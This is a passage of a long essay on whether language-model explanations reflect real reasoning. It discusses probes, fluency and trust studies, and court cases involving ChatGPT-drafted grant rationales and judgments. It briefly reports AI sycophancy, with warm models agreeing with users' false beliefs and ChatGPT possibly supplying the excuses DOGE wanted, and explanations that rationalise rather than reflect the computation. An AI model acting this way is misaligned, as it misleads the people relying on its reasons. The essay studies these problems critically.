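Sun and colleagues later used similar tools to study three open models as they graded flawed solutions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a property off a model's internal activity. The probe found some trace of whether an argument was valid, but when a flawed argument ended in the right answer, the activity often looked like that of a valid one. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, so they replaced the activity at the final answer with activity recorded from a wrong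 answer. The model's verdict flipped, which showed that the answer had been causing the verdict on the reasoning, as the models' behaviour suggested. The three models are small, with at most 20 billion parameters, but they showed the same weakness as the leading models.

### The cases that remain

Nobody has yet traced the internal computation behind anything like the unit distance proof. The model wrote hundreds of pages to produce it, and each Anthropic diagram explains the computation of only one token. For work of that length, the best available evidence is still the result and how the model responds when the problem changes.

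OpenAI could narrow the remaining disagreement without any new science. It could publish the raw chain of thought and every failed attempt, which would show how much of the success came from selection. Researchers could then stop the model just before the crucial idea and change a fact it was about to use, such as how the primes split in a candidate field. A model that is assembling familiar steps should continue with a construction that no longer works, while one that is tracking which facts support each step should look for another field. Researchers could also repeat the run with a model trained on text that leaves out the closest precedents, although that would be very expensive.

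A loan decision is short enough to examine now, provided the lender has access to the model's internal activity. As in the Dallas experiment, the lender would leave the input unchanged, with the debt figure at 46%, and replace the features that represent the applicant's debt payments with features recorded from an application at 35%. If the refusal becomes an approval, the model was using the figure that its letter cites. If the refusal stays, and disappears only when the lender suppresses the features for the applicant's address, the letter is a rationalisation, even if it reads well.

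## Why readers take fluent text for thought

Someone who receives a refusal letter written by a language model can see only the words, not how the model produced them. Like most readers, she will judge the thinking behind the letter partly by how well it reads, a habit that was sensible for most of the history of writing.

### What a clear argument used to cost

A clear, well-organised argument takes effort to write. It takes far more effort from someone who doesn't know the subject, because he first has to learn enough not to give himself away. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how a difference in cost can carry information. If studying is easier for able people, employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability even if the degree taught nothing useful. Economists call this a *costly signal*. A written argument works as one when

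cost to an author who knows the subject < value to the author of a convincing argument < cost to an author who doesn't

Suppose a firm invites consultants to bid for £5,000 of work and asks each for an analysis of its accounts (the figures here are invented). The analysis takes £1,000 worth of time from a consultant who understands accounts and £9,000 worth from one who would have to learn accountancy first, so only the former will bid. If a language model can draft a convincing analysis for £20, both will bid, and the firm can't tell from the analyses which consultant understands accounts.

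Something like this seems to have happened on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found in 2025 that employers there had been willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, until language models could do the tailoring.

Fluent writing was never a perfect sign of thought. People have always hired ghostwriters, and press officers have long defended decisions they had no part in. Judging thought by fluency was also unfair to people who thought clearly but wrote in a second language. Still, the probability that someone who had not reasoned would produce a polished argument was relatively low, and that probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Other ways of judging a source don't easily replace fluency. Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present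 a new problem.

Michael Rowe, in *Fluency is not evidence of quality*, accepts that a student who wrote clearly had usually thought clearly, but says this no longer holds. He also argues against the usual remedy, which he once recommended himself, of teaching readers to spot invented references and gaps in the logic. It depends on models making such mistakes, and they make fewer as they improve. Once the citations are accurate and the claims carefully qualified, a trained reader has no such mistakes to find and still doesn't know whether anybody thought about the subject.

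Rowe is right that better output doesn't restore the signal, because a student who hasn't thought about the question can hand in as good an essay as one who has. But he goes too far in calling the quality of the output "noise". A sound argument supports its conclusion whoever or whatever wrote it, and a reader who only wants the right answer is better off with a model that usually gives it. A teacher, however, wants to know what the student understands, and a loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused her.

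### Easy to read, easy to believe

Readers trust clear writing partly because it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. It is part of the reader's experience, unlike surface fluency, which is a property of the wording, but well-written text usually produces it. People tend to judge a statement truer when they find it easier to process. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, lists this "truth effect" among the weaknesses that make readers vulnerable to language models, along with excessive reliance on automation.

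In a classic 1977 study, Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Statements that appeared each time gained credibility, though the students had learnt nothing new about them. Repetition could raise credibility for reasons other than easier reading, so in 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied only the colour of the print. People were more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when the print stood out clearly from the background.

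Christian Unkelbach showed in 2007 that people can learn to associate ease of processing with falsehood. After practice in which the easy statements tended to be false, participants judged new statements *less* true when they were easy to process. This suggests that people treat ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two usually go together. If so, readers could unlearn the habit, provided they found out when they were wrong. An employer on Freelancer.com finds out when the work arrives, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may never learn that the answer was mistaken.

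Readers also credited computers with understanding long before computers wrote well. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, swapped the pronouns and fitted what remained into a stock reply, so that a complaint about "my boyfriend" came back as a remark about "your boyfriend". When it found no keyword, it printed a phrase such as "please go on". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because of its words is now called the *ELIZA effect*.

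Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant of almost anything without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users therefore supplied the reasoning that the program lacked. The story of Weizenbaum's secretary wanting privacy while she used the program is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary, which they don't think understands them.

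### What the experiments measured

Recent experiments on chatbots have measured how credible people find a system, how likely they think its answer is to be right, and whether they adopt the answer. None of these measures shows whether people believe the system reasoned, since people rely on a calculator without supposing that it thinks.

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands studied credibility by combining eloquent or curt wording with correct or false answers. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent system that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Users may still have valued accuracy. The two ratings would match if eloquence and accuracy each added the same amount to a system's credibility, though eloquence could then fully make up for a wrong answer.

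A conversational manner has a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one prompt from a prepared set, received false information in a more or a less conversational style, and rated its credibility. Participants gave the more conversational version higher ratings, even for claims as extreme as ginger working better against cancer than chemotherapy.

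Liao and Sundar found that the conversational style weakened people's assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Of these measures, that assumption is the closest to a belief about thinking. But the assistant gave false information, so the experiment doesn't show that the style made people worse at telling true from false. The style may have made them more trusting of everything.

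### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Some saw GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others saw GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. They could read the model's explanation but not the probability the model assigned to its answer.

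This allowed Steyvers and colleagues to measure two gaps. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence in the model matches it. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people's confidence does. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 46% but writes an explanation that makes readers 95% sure. The probability then contains information about the model's reliability that the explanation didn't convey.

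When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across a range of model confidence, and on these GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM 2 50%. A participant who expected a chatbot's usual performance would therefore have guessed too high.

That doesn't explain the effect of length. In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three different lengths, each worded with low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. People were treating the extra words as extra support, but the model had picked its answer first and written the explanation in response to a second prompt, so the explanation's length couldn't have affected accuracy.

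### Adopting the answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use a chatbot's answers. In three experiments, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials of an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have intuitive but wrong answers. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

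PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* gives the accuracy in the first experiment: about 46% for people working alone, 71% for people whose chatbot was right, and about 31% for people whose chatbot was wrong. Shaw and Nave report the difference between right and wrong chatbots as a Cohen's h of 0.81, a measure of the distance between two proportions:

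h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The effect size, calculated from the rounded figures of 0.71 and 0.31, is about 0.82, and by convention anything above 0.8 is large. People who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers had misled them.

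Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from using a calculator for a sum, where the person still decides what the sum is for. The effect persisted under time pressure. It also persisted when people were paid for right answers and told after each question how they had done, though this combination may have weakened it. People surrendered more often if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed hard thinking less.

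The word "surrender" makes the behaviour sound more foolish than it was. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, so if people's behaviour stayed the same, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 15/(25 + 15) = 37.5% of the time. Most chatbots would do much better than that on these questions. People also became more confident in wrong answers, which is harder to defend.

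The experiments also didn't vary how well the chatbot wrote, so they can't show that fluency caused people to accept its answers. Shaw and Nave suggest that fast, fluent, authoritative output encourages surrender. That is plausible, but an older explanation doesn't depend on fluency. *Automation bias*, which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described in 1996, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Much of the early research concerned pilots and cockpit systems that gave warnings and instructions rather than arguments. Some of the deference people show to chatbots is probably automation bias, and would remain if chatbots wrote badly.

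People who are asked to judge text carefully still seem to be swayed by its form. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators scored several models' answers over three rounds. They often conflated criteria they were supposed to keep separate, such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and let well-formed errors pass. The scoring method also changed between rounds, so it isn't certain that density caused this.

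### Friendly answers

A friendly tone can make a chatbot less accurate as well as more persuasive. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, and their accuracy fell most when the user expressed sadness or other emotions.

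In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which was right on three and wrong on the other three. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot wrongly answered the Anopheles mosquito, which isn't a single animal, instead of the Champawat tigress. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's.

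Not every pleasant manner has this effect. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that people taking a difficult quiz were less easily misled by a polite chatbot. Politeness and warmth are different, and it would be rash to predict from tone alone which way a reader will err.

### Equally polished, unequally reliable

Polished systems differ too much in reliability for readers to apply one level of trust to all of them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, on which a model may decline to answer. In autumn 2026 it reported each model's "hallucination rate", the share of the questions it did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

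A model's guessing rate g is the probability that it answers a question it can't answer correctly, and it determines how much a reader learns from the fact that the model answered. If a model can answer correctly, it does, so the likelihood ratio is 1/g. The last column below assumes, for illustration only, that every model can answer half of the questions.

| Model | Guessing rate | Likelihood ratio of an answer | Chance that an answer is right |
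|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 9 | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 25 | 96% |

The models differ in how much they know, so the last column doesn't rank them. A model that guesses often can still be right more often overall if it knows more. The test also concerns facts, and a model could admit ignorance readily and still reason badly. But all four models write fluently, so a reader can't tell from the style of an answer whether the model's likelihood ratio is nearer 2 or 25, and has to find out from someone who has tested the model.

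### What helps, and where warnings fail

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more sceptical. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before going on, some could choose whether to click, and some had none of these. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, although that wouldn't explain an effect among people who had to click.

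Warnings sometimes work. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment with 419 people, a warning about invented content lowered the perceived accuracy of texts with minor or major fabrications but left ratings of genuine texts about the same. This is better than general suspicion, which would have lowered both. The warning may have worked partly because participants were asked to rate the texts and so were already looking for faults, whereas a small icon in the middle of a conversation is easier to ignore.

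People don't always check an answer, even when they have the means to. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked everything and some checked nothing, and the choice depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how far they trusted chatbots, than on the answer itself. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, by Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, cites research in which clicking on a chatbot's sources helped people rely on it more appropriately, but few users click on them.

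In Yazan's experiment, people who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who did ordinary web searches were not. The researchers had planted the errors in one chatbot, so a second system was unlikely to repeat them. Consulting a second system may help less outside the laboratory, where two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

Asking for more explanation can backfire. Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) note in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* that explanations can reduce automation bias, but too much detail can increase it. Reading a chain of thought more closely may not help much, since people did badly at identifying which earlier sentence had prompted a later one. Making text harder to read doesn't seem to help either. In a 2007 experiment, people did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test when the questions were in a faint, difficult font, but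 in 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled the results with those of 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect.

Changing the wording worked better. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the probability the model assigned to its answer, so that low-probability answers began with an expression of doubt. People then estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers had to do the matching themselves, by choosing which version of the explanation to show. A model can write "I'm not sure" as easily as "certainly", so the phrase is informative only as long as a developer makes sure it matches how often the model is right.

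## Organisations that acted on generated reasons

When an organisation acts on generated reasons, other people may lose money or go to prison, whereas someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle harms nobody else. The people affected can sometimes challenge the organisation's decision in court. Lawsuits produce evidence that laboratory experiments can't, because officials may have to testify about what they typed, read and signed.

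### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholars, writers and research institutions. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, were cancelled by letter. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, decided the two resulting lawsuits. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the cancellations the largest mass termination of awarded grants in the agency's history.

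The people responsible for the letters worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending. Techdirt reproduces long extracts from McMahon's opinion describing the actions of two of them, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. Fox first searched the grants for keywords. He then gave ChatGPT short project descriptions from a spreadsheet, with a prompt that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a factual answer of under 120 characters, or about 20 words, starting with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. He also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", presumably so that the results would read like an official's notes.

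The prompt put the verdict before the explanation. Unless Fox's version of ChatGPT wrote a hidden chain of thought first, the explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict, because ChatGPT had already written "Yes." The words "at all" also made a "Yes" easy to justify. Fox testified that he hadn't defined DEI for ChatGPT and had no idea how it understood the term.

One of the projects used special imaging to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses. ChatGPT classified it as DEI in a single sentence that linked it to "Jewish thought". It also classified a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs as DEI. Nearly any project about a people or a religion relates to diversity at least a little. "Yes" may therefore have been a correct answer to the question Fox asked, absurd as it looks, but the question was a poor way to choose which grants to cancel.

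Fox copied the rationales into the spreadsheets that DOGE used to select grants. DOGE combined them with ratings by NEH staff, who had marked awards high, medium or low for promoting DEI. According to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), a filing by the plaintiffs, staff rated a book about Black and indigenous farmers in the Midwest as "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and environmental justice. People could evidently write this kind of rationale without a chatbot.

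The generated answers may have affected the outcome less than the spreadsheets suggest. Fox and Cavanaugh overruled the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, when he recommended keeping certain grants, and just before the letters went out they added others that staff had marked "N/A". Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, reports that only about 40 grants awarded under President Biden survived, and quotes a letter telling one recipient that the NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. That reason differs from the one in the spreadsheets and is probably closer to what caused the decision.

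DOGE staff acknowledged that they hadn't examined any applications or underlying materials, CBS News reports. McMahon also found "not a scintilla of evidence" that they had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense, according to the Miami Herald's *DOGE slammed by judge for AI use in cutting $100 million*. At 20 words each, the rationales would have taken only a few hours to read. The prompt replaced the far longer task of checking them against the applications.

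### ChatGPT as the government's instrument

The government argued in court that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. SDNY Blog quotes McMahon's reply, which compared this argument to that of Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, whose excuse was that the devil made her do it. Because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, McMahon saw "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT", and called the chatbot the government's "chosen instrument".

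Her reply shows who was responsible, but not whether ChatGPT reasoned, because a government would have been just as responsible for the result if it had hired a brilliant analyst to apply the same criterion.

Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) sets out the three grounds on which McMahon ruled against the government:

1. DOGE had no statutory authority. Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the agency's chair, but Fox drafted and sent the letters, and McDonald only let his name appear on them. McMahon called that signature a "fig leaf".
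2. The terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because DOGE chose grants for the viewpoint it thought they expressed.
3. They violated the equal protection guarantee in the Fifth Amendment, because DOGE disqualified projects for the mere presence of characteristics such as race or religion.

None of these grounds depends on how ChatGPT reached its answers. If a panel of historians had applied DOGE's criterion and written careful rationales, DOGE would still have lacked authority and would still have selected grants by viewpoint. On the First Amendment, McMahon says explicitly that DOGE's aim mattered "regardless of whether DOGE's classifications were coherent". Techdirt describes the ruling as a finding that the cuts were "arbitrary and capricious", the usual American test for badly reasoned agency decisions, but that isn't one of the three grounds.

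McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted excuses to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the user. She said the "utter lack of reasoning" behind many rationales suggested this. She may be right, since chatbots tend to agree with their users, but the wording of the question could have produced the same answers without any wish to please. Her comments don't establish a rule that agencies can't use chatbots or that generated reasons are invalid.

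McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, and the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, says she ordered the government to restore every grant. Collins reported the next day that it wasn't clear whether the government would appeal. McMahon is a trial judge, so other courts don't have to follow her ruling.

### A line left in a judgment

A line left by mistake in a ruling showed that a judge in the Argentine province of Chubut had used a chatbot. On 4 June 2025 he sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat in the town of Esquel and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. Much of the case rested on footage from neighbours' security cameras. A police officer who watched it said he recognised the man, and an expert compared the images with photographs of the man and his car. The defence asked the judge to exclude both pieces of evidence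 because it had seen no official record of how the police copied the footage, and because the expert's report was dated later than the day set for his examination.

The judge rejected both objections in part IV of his written judgment. Just above that part, he had left the sentence "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". Three appeal judges noticed this while deciding the man's appeal. They annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025).

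The reasons given in Part IV are that the defence hadn't shown how the missing records harmed its case, and that experts routinely date a report later than the examination. These read like ordinary legal reasons. But Chubut's constitution requires judges to give adequate logical and legal grounds, and under its code of criminal procedure, dogmatic assertions and ritual phrases are no substitute.

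The appeal judges' main objection was that nobody could tell whose reasoning part IV contained. One of them, Martín Zacchino, said the trial judge might have reached his own conclusion and used the chatbot to tidy the wording, or might have typed in the facts and let the program devise the legal answer. Zacchino also cited an established principle that a judgment lacks reasons if the judge never writes them down, however good his thinking was, or if the written reasons don't justify the result. Part IV doesn't clearly fail in either way. In effect, the chamber added a third kind of failure, in which the written reasons are acceptable but nobody can establish that they are the judge's.

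Hernán Dal Verme treated part IV as equivalent to a dogmatic assertion, because its author and its sources were both unknown. The instruction to leave out citations had made this worse, since the parties couldn't check what the argument relied on. Dal Verme looked for reasons that the trial judge had given elsewhere, but when announcing the verdict aloud, the judge had said only that he had considered the two objections and found the evidence valid. Dal Verme also asked whether the chatbot had information about the man's earlier convictions, which could have biased its answer.

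Carina Estefanía thought that signing a judgment containing that sentence showed, at the least, poor supervision of the chatbot. The province's rules on AI require judges to review everything it produces. She also noticed that part IV ends as if the judge had weighed the evidence before deciding whether he was allowed to use it.

The leftover sentence is good evidence that the judge didn't reread the page carefully, but weak evidence about who did the reasoning. He could easily have received the same sentence whether he asked the chatbot to polish his own draft or to give him an answer. "Re-edited" implies an earlier version, but either the judge or the chatbot could have written it.

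Part IV also contains a more ordinary mistake. It refers to video evidence that the prosecution had "presented and reproduced", but the prosecution never played the video at the trial, as Zacchino mentions in a footnote. Either the judge or the chatbot could have made the mistake, and an appeal court can identify it without knowing which.

### The annulment reversed

On 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, overturned the annulment in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge publishes, not how he arrived at them. The court said a judge's deliberation is secret and he doesn't have to account for the materials he used or rejected. It also said that breaking the rules on AI breaches a judge's duties, but that a court can annul a judgment only if there was a serious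 violation of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to one of the parties. It sent the case back to the chamber for different judges to decide the man's original objections to his conviction.

The two courts disagreed about the purpose of the duty to give reasons. The Esquel chamber asked whether the published reasons were the judge's own, while the higher court asked only whether others could examine them. Under the higher court's approach, the loan officer who disliked an address could send his letter about the 46%, because it gives a valid ground. American credit rules forbid that letter because they require lenders to give the reasons they actually used.

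There is a good argument for the higher court's approach. Nobody can inspect a judge's thoughts, whether or not he used a chatbot, but anyone can test whether his published reasons support his conclusion. If they don't, the defendant can appeal. Inquiries into how judges reach their decisions could also threaten their independence.

But the higher court also insisted that every decision must come from the judge's own reasoning, and that his control over the chatbot must be real, critical and exercised before he rules. It is hard to see how an appeal court could enforce this from the published text alone. A chatbot could probably have written an equally presentable part IV that accepted the defence's objections. If so, the quality of the version that rejected them is weak evidence that anybody weighed one outcome against the other.

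A criminal appeal chamber in Morón, near Buenos Aires, took a similar view of a lawyer's work in August 2026. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that he had left fragments of a chatbot conversation in an appeal. The chamber held that using AI was not in itself a ground for annulment, and that the consequences depended on whether his arguments were adequate and whether anyone had been harmed. This approach is easier to accept for a lawyer than for a judge, because a lawyer's job is to argue for his client whatever he privately believes. In September 2025, a civil chamber in the same city had thrown out an appeal because it cited precedents that a chatbot had invented. The fault in that case was false content, which the court could establish by looking up the cases.

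### Colombia's ruling and the work of clerks

In ruling T-323/2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's openly declared use of ChatGPT. A mother had asked the courts to exempt her autistic son from charges for his therapy. An appeal judge ruled in her favour, and at the end of his judgment he printed several questions he had asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the rights of autistic children, and its answers. *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) compares the Constitutional Court's ruling with the Esquel annulment.

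When the Constitutional Court called on the judge to explain himself, he said he had made his decision before he consulted ChatGPT, and the court accepted that he hadn't delegated it. The court allowed judges to use such tools, but a decision is invalid unless a human judge assesses the case and decides it. Judges can't use ChatGPT's answers as a source of law or a replacement for legal analysis, and they have to watch for made-up rulings and statutes in its output.

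If the judge had already decided, as he said in his defence, ChatGPT's answers weren't among his reasons, so the court accepted the generated text partly because it hadn't influenced the result. Researchers hope, by contrast, that a chain of thought does influence the model's answer. The court's acceptance makes sense only if the rest of the judgment gave the reasons that did influence the judge.

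Both courts relied on the principle of the *natural judge*, the right to have one's case decided by a judge the law has already designated. Giammalva Bonfigli thinks this principle can't explain what is wrong with using a chatbot, because clerks have long drafted judgments that judges then revise and sign. At the US Supreme Court, for example, law clerks draft opinions for the justices to edit. He asks why a chatbot's draft would violate the defendant's right if a clerk's draft doesn't.

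He considers three possible answers:

- A clerk is an identifiable official whom the court can discipline, and a chatbot is an outside tool. But judges also borrow arguments from textbooks, and what matters is whether they make those arguments their own.
- A clerk knows the case file, and a chatbot may invent things. But clerks make mistakes too, and a judge can check either one's work.
- A judge supervises a clerk but may copy from a chatbot without thinking. But some judges sign their clerks' drafts unread, and others might check a chatbot's draft carefully.

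He concludes that who wrote the text matters less than whether others can verify that the judge examined it critically. The arrangements around clerks don't guarantee critical examination, but they make it possible for somebody to check, which a judge's private use of a chatbot does not.

Giammalva Bonfigli also addresses the claim that a clerk reasons while a chatbot only produces plausible text. He thinks it matters philosophically but has little legal importance, because the law requires the judge who signs a draft to take responsibility for its reasoning and be able to defend it, whether or not whoever wrote it understood it. On this view, a court need not settle whether machines reason. The question still matters in practice, since a draft written without understanding is more likely to contain mistakes, and he accepts that they may be harder to spot.

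A judge who doubts a paragraph in a draft can also ask the clerk why she wrote it, and her answer will often help the judge check it. If the judge asks a chatbot, its explanation may not match what it did, as with the model that described carrying the 1.

Neither court's test reliably detects delegation. The Esquel chamber caught a judge who forgot to delete a line, but a judge who had deleted it could have delegated just as much without anyone noticing. The Colombian court relied on the judge's own account of the order of events. Even an honest judge could be mistaken about that, since people readily explain choices they never made.

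Courts can't rely on chatbot text left in by mistake to reveal AI use if most judgments involve AI. BarilocheOpina's *el 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that administrative courts in Río Negro, the province north of Chubut, used AI assistance for 3,461 of 4,373 rulings in the first half of 2026. "Assistance" could mean anything from formatting to a full draft. The article says that judges remain responsible for the final decision, but that doesn't show how closely they read what they sign.

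### A refund and an airfare

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte refunded the final instalment of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report reviewed a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the employment department published the report, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it cited academic works that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

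Keeping every conclusion after removing the sources was meant to be reassuring, but it may also mean that the conclusions never depended on those sources. Rudge noticed that the new version sometimes replaced a single invented reference with several real ones, which he took as a sign that the original claims hadn't rested on any particular evidence. Deloitte's consultants may have had other good grounds, such as their own examination of the system, but in that case they hadn't based their conclusions on the references.

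The Air Canada case concerns a statement of policy rather than an argument. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had denied that it was liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member thought this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument, much as McMahon later rejected the government's argument about ChatGPT. The tribunal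 member also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another. Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model.

### Which faults better text would cure

One way to tell these faults apart is to ask whether the problem would have remained if the generated text had been accurate and well argued.

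| Case | Who produced the text, and who adopted it | What they checked | Main fault | Would better text have cured it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities grants | ChatGPT; DOGE, under the NEH chair's name | No applications, and no sign of a meaningful check on the rationales | Lack of authority, and unconstitutional criteria | No |
| Esquel conviction | A chatbot, to an unknown extent; the trial judge | Not enough to notice the leftover sentence | Possibly missing judgement | The two courts disagreed |
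| Colombian therapy case | ChatGPT, for the printed answers; the appeal judge | The judge said he had decided beforehand | None, according to the Constitutional Court | No cure needed |
| Deloitte report | Deloitte, with help from GPT-4o; Deloitte, then the department that published it | Evidently not every reference | False content, and possibly missing judgement | Only if the conclusions rested on the sources |
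| Air Canada | The airline's chatbot; the airline, by putting it on its website | No sign that anyone had compared its answers with the policy | False content | Yes |

Cases like Air Canada's should become rarer as models make fewer factual mistakes. But better models won't give DOGE authority over grants, and they may make it harder to detect when nobody has exercised judgement. Invented references and stray sentences led people to look more closely at the Deloitte report and the Esquel judgment. If a lender's refusal letters contained no errors, applicants would have no such clue, even if nobody at the lender had read the letters.

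## Who answers for and owns a decision built on generated text

Suppose a lender's language model recommends refusing a loan application and gives a paragraph of reasons, and a credit manager signs the recommendation. If the refusal is unlawful, the lender will probably have to compensate the applicant. This is *liability*, which the law often assigns to somebody who had no part in the decision. *Answerability* means being the party others can properly ask to give and defend the reasons. The manager is answerable here because he signed. *Ownership* means having judged the reasons for a decision and accepted it as one's own.

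Whether the manager owns the refusal depends on what he did before signing, which his signature doesn't show. If he checked the 46% against the applicant's payslips and considered whether the 40% limit made sense for someone about to pay off a car, he owns the decision, although he wrote none of the words. If he signed it unread along with thirty others, he doesn't own it, but he is just as answerable and the lender is just as liable.

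### Finding somebody to blame

The simplest position is that whoever uses the tool owns the result. Horwitz (2025) writes in *Thinking fast and slow*, a blog post for Britain's actuarial profession, that responsibility stays with "the firm, the board, the individual" when a generated recommendation goes wrong. The rulings on Air Canada's chatbot and the humanities grants followed a similar principle. This position gives organisations a good reason to test a tool before they use it.

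But it identifies who pays without ensuring that anybody judged the reasons. A lender could treat compensation as a running cost and settle every successful claim without anyone at the company ever thinking about an application. Horwitz's list also leaves open which of the three has to explain the refusal to the applicant.

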